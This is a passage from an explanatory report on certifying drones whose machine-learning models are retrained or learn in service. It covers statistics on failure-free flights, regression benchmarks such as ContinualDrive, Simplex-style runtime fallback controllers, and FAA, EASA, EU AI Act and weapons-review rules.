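Even a long run of safe flights supports only a modest claim. If each flight fails with probability p, the chance of n independent flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

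p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 flights without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 flights without a failure, or 600 days for ten drones each making five flights a day. A single failure in n flights raises the bound from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that, if the true failure rate were above it, a run with no failures would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the drone is safe.

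The flights also have to be independent and resemble later use. Ten drones flying the same route on a calm morning provide much less evidence than ten flights in varied weather. Failures can be strongly linked, as in the two Amazon crashes, which happened four minutes apart and had the same cause.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence supports a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software, so every new version restarts the count of failure-free flights. If a ten-drone fleet received three new versions a day, each version would fly about 17 times before it was replaced. If none of those flights failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 16 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

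Waiting for enough flights before deployment is often impossible. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the same problem for cars, where large-scale use must be justified by evidence that only large-scale use can supply.

### How much of the old record counts

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record can support confidence in a new one. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a few stated beliefs and assumes the worst case that fits them. The table applies their formula to an invented drone. Engineers want 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most 1 per cent per flight. They were 90 per cent confident that the old version met a stricter limit of 0.01 per cent, and are 99 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. The old version has flown 76 times without a failure and the new one 20 times.

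| Possibility | Initial weight | Chance of no failures | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the stricter goal | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.881 |
| Both fail at about 1% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| The old one is almost perfect, the new one fails at about 1% | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.008 |

Dividing the first product by the sum of all three gives a confidence of 95 per cent. So 20 new flights are enough, compared with 300 if the engineers start with no prior information.

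The saving depends almost entirely on the belief that the new version is no worse. If confidence in this drops to 80 per cent, the new version needs about 190 flights. The old version's success can't make the third possibility less likely, because an almost perfect old version would have produced the same record. A very long record can raise the number of flights the new version needs, since it makes the third possibility more likely relative to the second.

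Zhao's team found the same pattern for cars. An old version needed 69 million miles without a death to support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. A new version then needed another 19 million miles at 99 per cent belief, or about 170 million at 80 per cent.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) studied a change of season and left software updates to future work. They calculated that 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter could replace only about 120 in summer, even with 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous.

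### The York proposal

Retraining also weakens the written argument for a model's safety. Engineers call this argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. Researchers at the University of York had already developed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for learned models that covers requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. Repeating all of it after every update is slow and expensive. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, therefore propose redoing only the parts that a change affects:

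1. Before deployment, engineers list the assumptions in the safety case and build monitors that trigger when one stops being true.
2. After a trigger, or when developers want to change the model, people assess which parts of the case are affected. They may restrict where the system operates instead of retraining it.
3. If they do retrain, they keep as much of the model frozen as they can, repeat the affected checks and update the monitors.

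One of the paper's examples is a classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 that encounters a certain class of object once every ten hours. It misclassifies one about every 77 hours. If the objects start to appear every hour, it misclassifies one about every 7.7 hours, even though the model hasn't changed. A monitor that counts detections of that class could reveal that the objects are appearing more often.

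The proposal is still a concept and covers only offline retraining. Picardi and colleagues say they don't yet have a strategy for partly re-assuring models that learn incrementally. They also acknowledge that even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably, which is the main difficulty with their idea. Freezing layers limits which weights change, but every output still depends on the retrained layers. Retraining only the last layer of the palm-sized drone's network, for example, could still change every position estimate. Evidence that the old images are labelled correctly can carry over to a new version, but the complete model has to be tested again.

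### ContinualDrive

The closest benchmark for measuring how often an updated model is no worse than the one it replaces is ContinualDrive, which was built for self-driving cars. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Each takes the positions of surrounding road users and outputs a path for the car. The benchmark doesn't test cameras or object detectors.

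The team trained each planner offline on seven groups of recorded human driving, one after another. They used four methods: retraining all the weights, training only small added layers called adapters, training adapters with replay, and training adapters with gradient projection, which removes the parts of a gradient that would disturb earlier skills. The team did 24 runs in total, using two random seeds and one reversed order of the groups.

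They tested every version in two ways. The open-loop test measures how far the planned path is from the human driver's. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 20 seconds, so its errors affect what happens next. The table shows the main runs.

| Version | PlanTF, closed-loop score | PlanTF, open-loop error | Diffusion Planner, closed-loop score | Diffusion Planner, open-loop error |
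|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0.528 | 3.6 m | 0.823 | 3.0 m |
| All weights retrained | 0.258 | 5.5 m | 0.538 | 8.4 m |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 4.8 m | 0.318 | 11.2 m |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 3.0 m | 0.828 | 3.8 m |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 4.2 m | 0.832 | 3.9 m |

The final version did not measurably improve on the deployed planner in closed loop in any of the 24 runs. PlanTF's closed-loop score fell in all 12 of its runs, although its open-loop error improved in six of them. All six would have passed a release rule based on that error. Silent testing could miss the same kind of decline, because it is also open-loop: the new model never controls the vehicle.

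A common measure of forgetting also did not show the damage. It compares a planner's final score on each group with its score just after learning that group. For PlanTF, this change averaged only −0.007. But the planner already scored 0.130 below the deployed version just after learning each group, and the measure does not include that loss.

In the main runs, the overall pass rate moved by 6 percentage points at most, but a typical PlanTF update changed the result, from pass to fail or the reverse, in more than a quarter of the scenarios outside the group the model was learning.

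The order of training also mattered. Diffusion Planner with plain adapters collapsed after training on the group labelled "stationary", wherever that group came in the sequence, but training on another group afterwards largely repaired the damage. Testing only the last version would have missed the collapse in those cases, even though an operator who released every version would already have put the broken planner on the road.

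The closed-loop scores come from 56 scenarios, too few to detect small gains reliably. On a larger set of 630, every final version from the main runs scored below its deployed planner, including the two that had seemed slightly better on the smaller set. The team gives no uncertainty ranges for the larger set, however. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but didn't beat the deployed versions, so forgetting wasn't the only problem. A different training recipe might do better.

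The test design transfers to drones, but the sizes of these losses don't, because drones face wind and move in three dimensions. A drone operator can compare each candidate with the version in service, let the candidate control a simulated aircraft, and list every case that the old version passed and the new one fails. ContinualDrive also keeps one group out of training to reveal losses outside the groups used for training.

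### A simple controller in reserve

Because tests before release can miss a regression, a drone also needs protection in flight. The Simplex arrangement provides this with a monitor that switches between a learned controller that no one has fully verified and a simple, verified fallback controller. Simplex hands over control completely, unlike a safety filter, which corrects individual commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback needn't match the learned controller's abilities. It can abandon the mission as long as it keeps the aircraft safe.

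Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built such a system for a surveillance drone:

1. At regular intervals, the monitor calculates every position that the drone could reach within two intervals, whatever the learned controller commands.
2. If any of those positions touches an obstacle, the fallback takes over.
3. The fallback steers the drone back to a region with a wider margin.
4. The monitor then returns control to the main controller.

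The drone took 10 seconds to fly a test course with the unprotected controller, which could let it collide, 24 seconds with only the fallback, and 14 seconds with both. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the main controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time, and a fallback prevented a possible failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each case the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer didn't run the fallback soon enough. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. They also flew a real 3DR Iris drone, but these counts come from the simulator.

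### Evidence from real aircraft

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of a related system on an F-16 fighter, in which software kept a human pilot within limits on acceleration, altitude and location. The paper reports that the aircraft stayed safe throughout. The software worked more like a safety filter, because it blended its commands with the pilot's instead of switching controllers. The tests didn't involve a learned controller.

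*Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, by Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, describes a safety monitor on a dedicated chip, used in flight tests on a helicopter drone. The paper gives no figures for how often the monitor intervened or raised a false alarm. The tests show that monitors can run on real aircraft, but not how well a fallback helps a drone recover from a bad model update.

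### Learning while the fallback flies

Simplex can also make in-flight training safer. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) let the learned controller's weights change only while the fallback is in control. The learned controller's commands aren't carried out during this time, but a simulation predicts what each would have done. The learned controller regains control only when the system is far enough from danger, or when a simulation shows that it wouldn't trigger another takeover soon.

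Correcting a learning controller's mistakes without penalising them can leave it dependent on the fallback. In a simulated balancing task, the team trained some controllers on the fallback's safe replacement commands and others on their own dangerous commands, with a penalty attached. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the controllers trained on safe replacements always eventually gave a dangerous command, while the penalised ones never did. The study's main systems were a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, so it provides no evidence from drones.

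Frequent switching is also risky. *SWIFT-Nav* (2025), a drone navigation system, prevents it by using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode, switching only after the need has lasted several steps, and staying in each mode for a minimum time. The same rules could stop a drone from alternating between a new model and an old one.

### What a monitor misses

A monitor that checks flight limits can't detect a wrongly identified target. If an update leads the detector to label a civilian lorry as a military vehicle, the drone may approach it smoothly, at a legal height and a safe distance from every obstacle. The drone breaks no limit, so the fallback never takes over. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such systems check physical safety, like collision avoidance. Its own method also checks whether a command keeps the mission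 feasible and avoids restricted areas, but these checks wouldn't reveal that the lorry is civilian.

Some monitors examine the model itself. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes a statistical model that uses a neural controller's internal signals to predict its performance, and so warns when the controller is operating outside the conditions engineers have validated. Engineers fit this statistical model in advance, using simulations. An update changes the controller's internal signals, so engineers would probably have to refit the statistical model for every new version.

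A fallback also needs room. A drone's stopping distance is

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

A drone flying at 10 metres per second needs 13 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds. At 20 metres per second it needs 46 metres. If the computer starts the fallback half a second late, as could happen on an overloaded processor, the faster drone needs 56 metres. A monitor that allows for such delays has to intervene much earlier, which keeps the learned controller out of narrow spaces.

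Finally, the monitor and the fallback need correct measurements. SOTER's guarantee assumes that the drone estimates its position accurately. In the Amazon crashes, the altitude reading was wrong, so a monitor using it would also have registered a landing. Amazon's previous drone had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground. Futurism's *Droning On* reports that Amazon rejects the suggestion that keeping the switches would have prevented the crashes.

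## What aviation and weapons rules say about systems that keep learning

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft enters service. The manufacturer tests a few examples, and every later copy is acceptable because it matches the approved design. A drone that changes its own weights no longer matches that design, and drones that learn in different places also come to differ from each other.

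Engineers certify software in a similar way. They start from what the aircraft must do, work out what each system must do, and continue down to individual pieces of code, checking that the requirements at each level cover those above. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, signed its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap explains that this process fails for a learned model, because no engineer can trace the model's thousands of weights back to the aircraft's requirements. Much of the missing evidence has to come from testing the finished model, and the results apply only to the weights it had when tested.

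### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Developers train learned AI and show that it is safe before it flies. No one can qualify every version of a learning AI, so the FAA says the safety argument has to cover the learning process.

A model that engineers retrain between flights still counts as learned AI. A developer may record data in service and use the data to train and release a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can update a model. It wants future methods to match the assurance effort to the size of the revision, but its roadmap doesn't provide one.

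The FAA warns that learning AI may pick up inaccurate information or lessons that don't generalise, and so become less safe than its original version. It suggests these systems may need new regulations, such as active monitoring or repeated certification. In its roadmap, the FAA gives this work a lower priority and expects it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027. By comparison, it estimates that methods for safety-critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years.

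Several of the drones in earlier sections show how hard it is to separate learned AI from learning AI. Neural-Fly changes only twelve coefficients, but it changes them in flight, so it is learning AI. RAPTOR's network adjusts to each aircraft through its internal memory, but its weights never change. It is learned AI if the test is fixed weights. A footnote in the roadmap, however, bases the distinction on whether the algorithm "adapts in the operational environment", which RAPTOR does. A drone that retrains itself between flights doesn't learn in flight, but it takes off with a version that no one has assessed. The categories depend only on whether a system adapts, although how much it can change matters more for safety.

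The FAA wants to gain experience with lower-risk uses first, and it calls small uncrewed aircraft ideal for this. Aviation software has a level based on the harm its failure could cause, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system that could make a small drone lose control. Many small drones need no design approval. American businesses can fly most drones under 25 kilograms without an airworthiness certificate, so no authority has to approve a new AI model before they load it.

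### Frozen at the time of approval

A March 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits the agency's guidance to training in which "the model is ‘frozen’ at the time of approval". It excludes online learning, EASA's term for learning while the system is in use, and restricts how critical a learned component may be.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
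|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| B | Hazardous | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| C | Major | Accepted | Not accepted |
| D | Minor | Accepted | Accepted |

EASA will initially accept these levels and plans to revisit them as experience grows. Issue 02 did not cover reinforcement learning, even if the finished controller was frozen.

The paper also excludes most of what people mean by an autonomous drone. EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI can act while a person keeps full oversight and can override it. Level 3 AI decides and acts by itself, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2, so a drone that chooses its own route without supervision would fall outside the guidance even if its weights never changed.

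EASA began turning the guidance into rules in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA's clearest statement on learning in use: "at this stage", "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". EASA expects developers to train models offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented change process, while operators watch for falling performance.

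The proposal therefore allows updates but not learning in flight. It is the first of two proposals. The second, planned for 2026, is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists the EU regulations on drone products, operations and airworthiness among those to be amended. Until those amendments are law, the proposal doesn't bind drone operators.

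In June 2026 EASA published a draft of Issue 03, with comments open until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 (EASA, 2026). This brings autonomous drones within the guidance, but doesn't necessarily mean they may learn in service, because engineers can do reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze the result before approval. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or for remotely supervised Level 3 systems before 2035, and none for unsupervised systems before 2050.

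Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly developing a standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, for showing that learned components are safe. Once accepted, it would spare manufacturers from negotiating a route to approval for each project. The FAA listed it in 2024 with no completion date, and as a standard for learned AI, meaning models that stay fixed after training. It would offer little help to a drone maker whose models keep learning in use.

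### The EU AI Act allows some learning in use

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, is more permissive than EASA. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of many regulated products. Article 15 allows some of these systems to keep learning after they go on sale. It requires developers to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. A detector that trains on its own pseudo-labels creates this kind of loop. Article 15 also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

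Article 43 requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the developer specified them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. The developer can therefore get approval for a planned range of changes as well as for the first version.

Drones can't simply use this route. The Act puts uncrewed aircraft covered by EU aviation law in a group of products to which most of its duties don't apply directly. Instead, Article 108 amends aviation law so that future aviation rules must take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 15, so the duty to control feedback loops carries over to aviation. The exemption for changes planned in advance doesn't carry over automatically, because Article 43 is in Section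 5. EASA could create a similar exemption, but its current proposal moves in the opposite direction.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For drones, the date when the aviation rules change matters more. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says only that the Act and the aviation rules must be applied coherently.

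### Retesting a weapon that has changed

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and EASA's rules don't cover military aircraft, so neither applies to Scaleout's strike drone. A drone sold for both civil and military use doesn't qualify for the Act's exclusion.

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires new verification and testing after any change made since a weapon's initial operational testing, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Developers have to repeat earlier tests on the changed software, with automated tools where feasible. New weights change how the software behaves, so a model retrained on the ground fits this procedure. A drone that retrained in flight would be using its new weights before anyone could run the tests, which would make in-flight learning very difficult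 to approve even without an explicit ban.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but it doesn't define when a modified weapon becomes a new one. An update might teach a drone's detector to recognise one more type of vehicle as a target. The airframe and explosive would be the same, but the drone could now attack vehicles it would previously have ignored. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends a review when a modification alters a weapon's function, which would seem to cover this case. It is less clear whether the guidance covers an update that only makes the detector more accurate in fog.

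Countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The guiding principles they adopted in 2019 call for risk assessments during design, development, testing and deployment. The principles aren't binding and don't specify when an updated model needs a new assessment.

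### An untested model or an outdated one

With a fixed model, it is easier to gather evidence of safety and to hold someone responsible. A model that changes every few seconds never builds up a record of safe flights. The FAA also insists that people, usually the designer or maintainer, be accountable for an AI system. If a drone has retrained itself on scenes the designer never saw, the designer can't vouch for it, and the operator probably doesn't know enough about the model to vouch for it either. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and be open to scrutiny after a failure. Investigators can rerun a fixed model on the recorded images, which is much harder with one that changed during its last flight.

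The objection is that a fixed model can become dangerous when the conditions around it change. The FAA requires developers of learned AI to consider in advance every operating condition the product will meet in its lifetime. This is reasonable for a landing aid at mapped airports but nearly impossible for a military detector, because an enemy can repaint its vehicles as soon as it discovers what the detector recognises.

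The longer approval takes, the more accuracy the deployed model loses. Suppose a detector loses one percentage point of accuracy for every week since its training, and the operator trains a new version as soon as the authority approves the last one. If approval takes four weeks, each version has lost four points when it enters service and eight when it is replaced.

| Approval time | Loss on entering service | Loss when replaced | Average loss |
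|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 point | 2 points | 1.5 points |
| 4 weeks | 4 points | 8 points | 6 points |
| 12 weeks | 12 points | 24 points | 18 points |

A faster approval would probably miss more faults. If one in 20 versions approved by the one-week process had a fault that lowered accuracy by another 40 points, the average loss would rise by 2 points, to 3.5. That is still less than the average loss under the four-week process, even if the longer process caught every fault. But this comparison treats all errors alike, and a small gain in average accuracy doesn't justify a fault that makes the drone fly into people.

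The example also shows that the usual argument against fixed models is an argument against slow approval, since neither the FAA nor EASA bans updates between flights. Operators can also limit where they use an outdated model. EASA requires developers to define an operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. If a detector fails in snow, the operator can stop flying it over snow until a new version is ready. A delivery company can usually accept that restriction, but an army under attack may not be able to. The case for rapid updates is therefore strongest for military drones, which the civil rules don't govern.

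### Approving each version or a range of changes

Approval of each version is simple to describe. An authority, or a developer working under its supervision, checks a particular set of weights, and nothing else may fly. Advance approval of a range works differently:

1. The developer states which parts of the model may change and which stay fixed.
2. It sets limits on the changes, or a test that every new version has to pass.
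3. It shows that any version within the limits would be safe.
4. Separate software that doesn't learn enforces the limits and records each change.
5. If a change would exceed them, the system keeps its current version or returns to an approved one.

The third step is much easier for some models than for others. For a controller like Neural-Fly, capping its few coefficients would limit the force it can command. The approved range would also have to limit how fast the coefficients change, to prevent oscillation.

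It is hard to tell from limits on each of a detector's weights which objects it might miss, so the developer has to define the allowed range by test results. A plan might allow any version trained with the same method that passes a fixed set of tests for each class. Approving such a plan is closer to approving the test than approving the model, which creates two problems.

The first problem is gradual decline. Suppose the plan lets a new version score up to 1 point lower than the previous one, to account for random variation. Twenty versions in a row could each lose a point, leaving the detector 20 points worse without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the authority originally approved would prevent this.

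The second is luck. Suppose a bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing the tests. If the developer trains 20 bad versions and submits each one, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

This assumes the results are independent. A fleet that retrains several times a day would make 20 attempts in about a week. The plan therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or require new test images, which someone would have to collect and label. Neither measure would stop a planted backdoor.

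The saving depends on how often the model changes. Suppose the review of one version takes 10 working days, while approval of a range takes 100 days at the start and one day for each version after that. The range becomes cheaper at the twelfth version:

- 12 separate reviews: 12 × 10 = 120 days
- one range and 12 checks: 100 + 12 × 1 = 112 days

An operator that updates once a month would reach that point in a year, while one that updates once a year would take 12 years. The second operator would gain little from a range, especially since the aircraft or its camera might well change before then and invalidate the original approval.

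Of the two, only range approval could work for learning in flight, because no one can review a version that exists for only a few seconds. The FAA points towards this approach when it says that assurance must cover the learning itself. It also plans research on runtime assurance, which includes monitors like the one in Simplex. One of its questions is why the backup shouldn't fly the aircraft all the time if it can guarantee safety. One reason is speed, since SOTER's drone flew much more slowly with only the backup. An authority would still have to decide whether the time saved is worth the added risk, and the answer is likely to differ between a parcel delivery and a search for a missing person.
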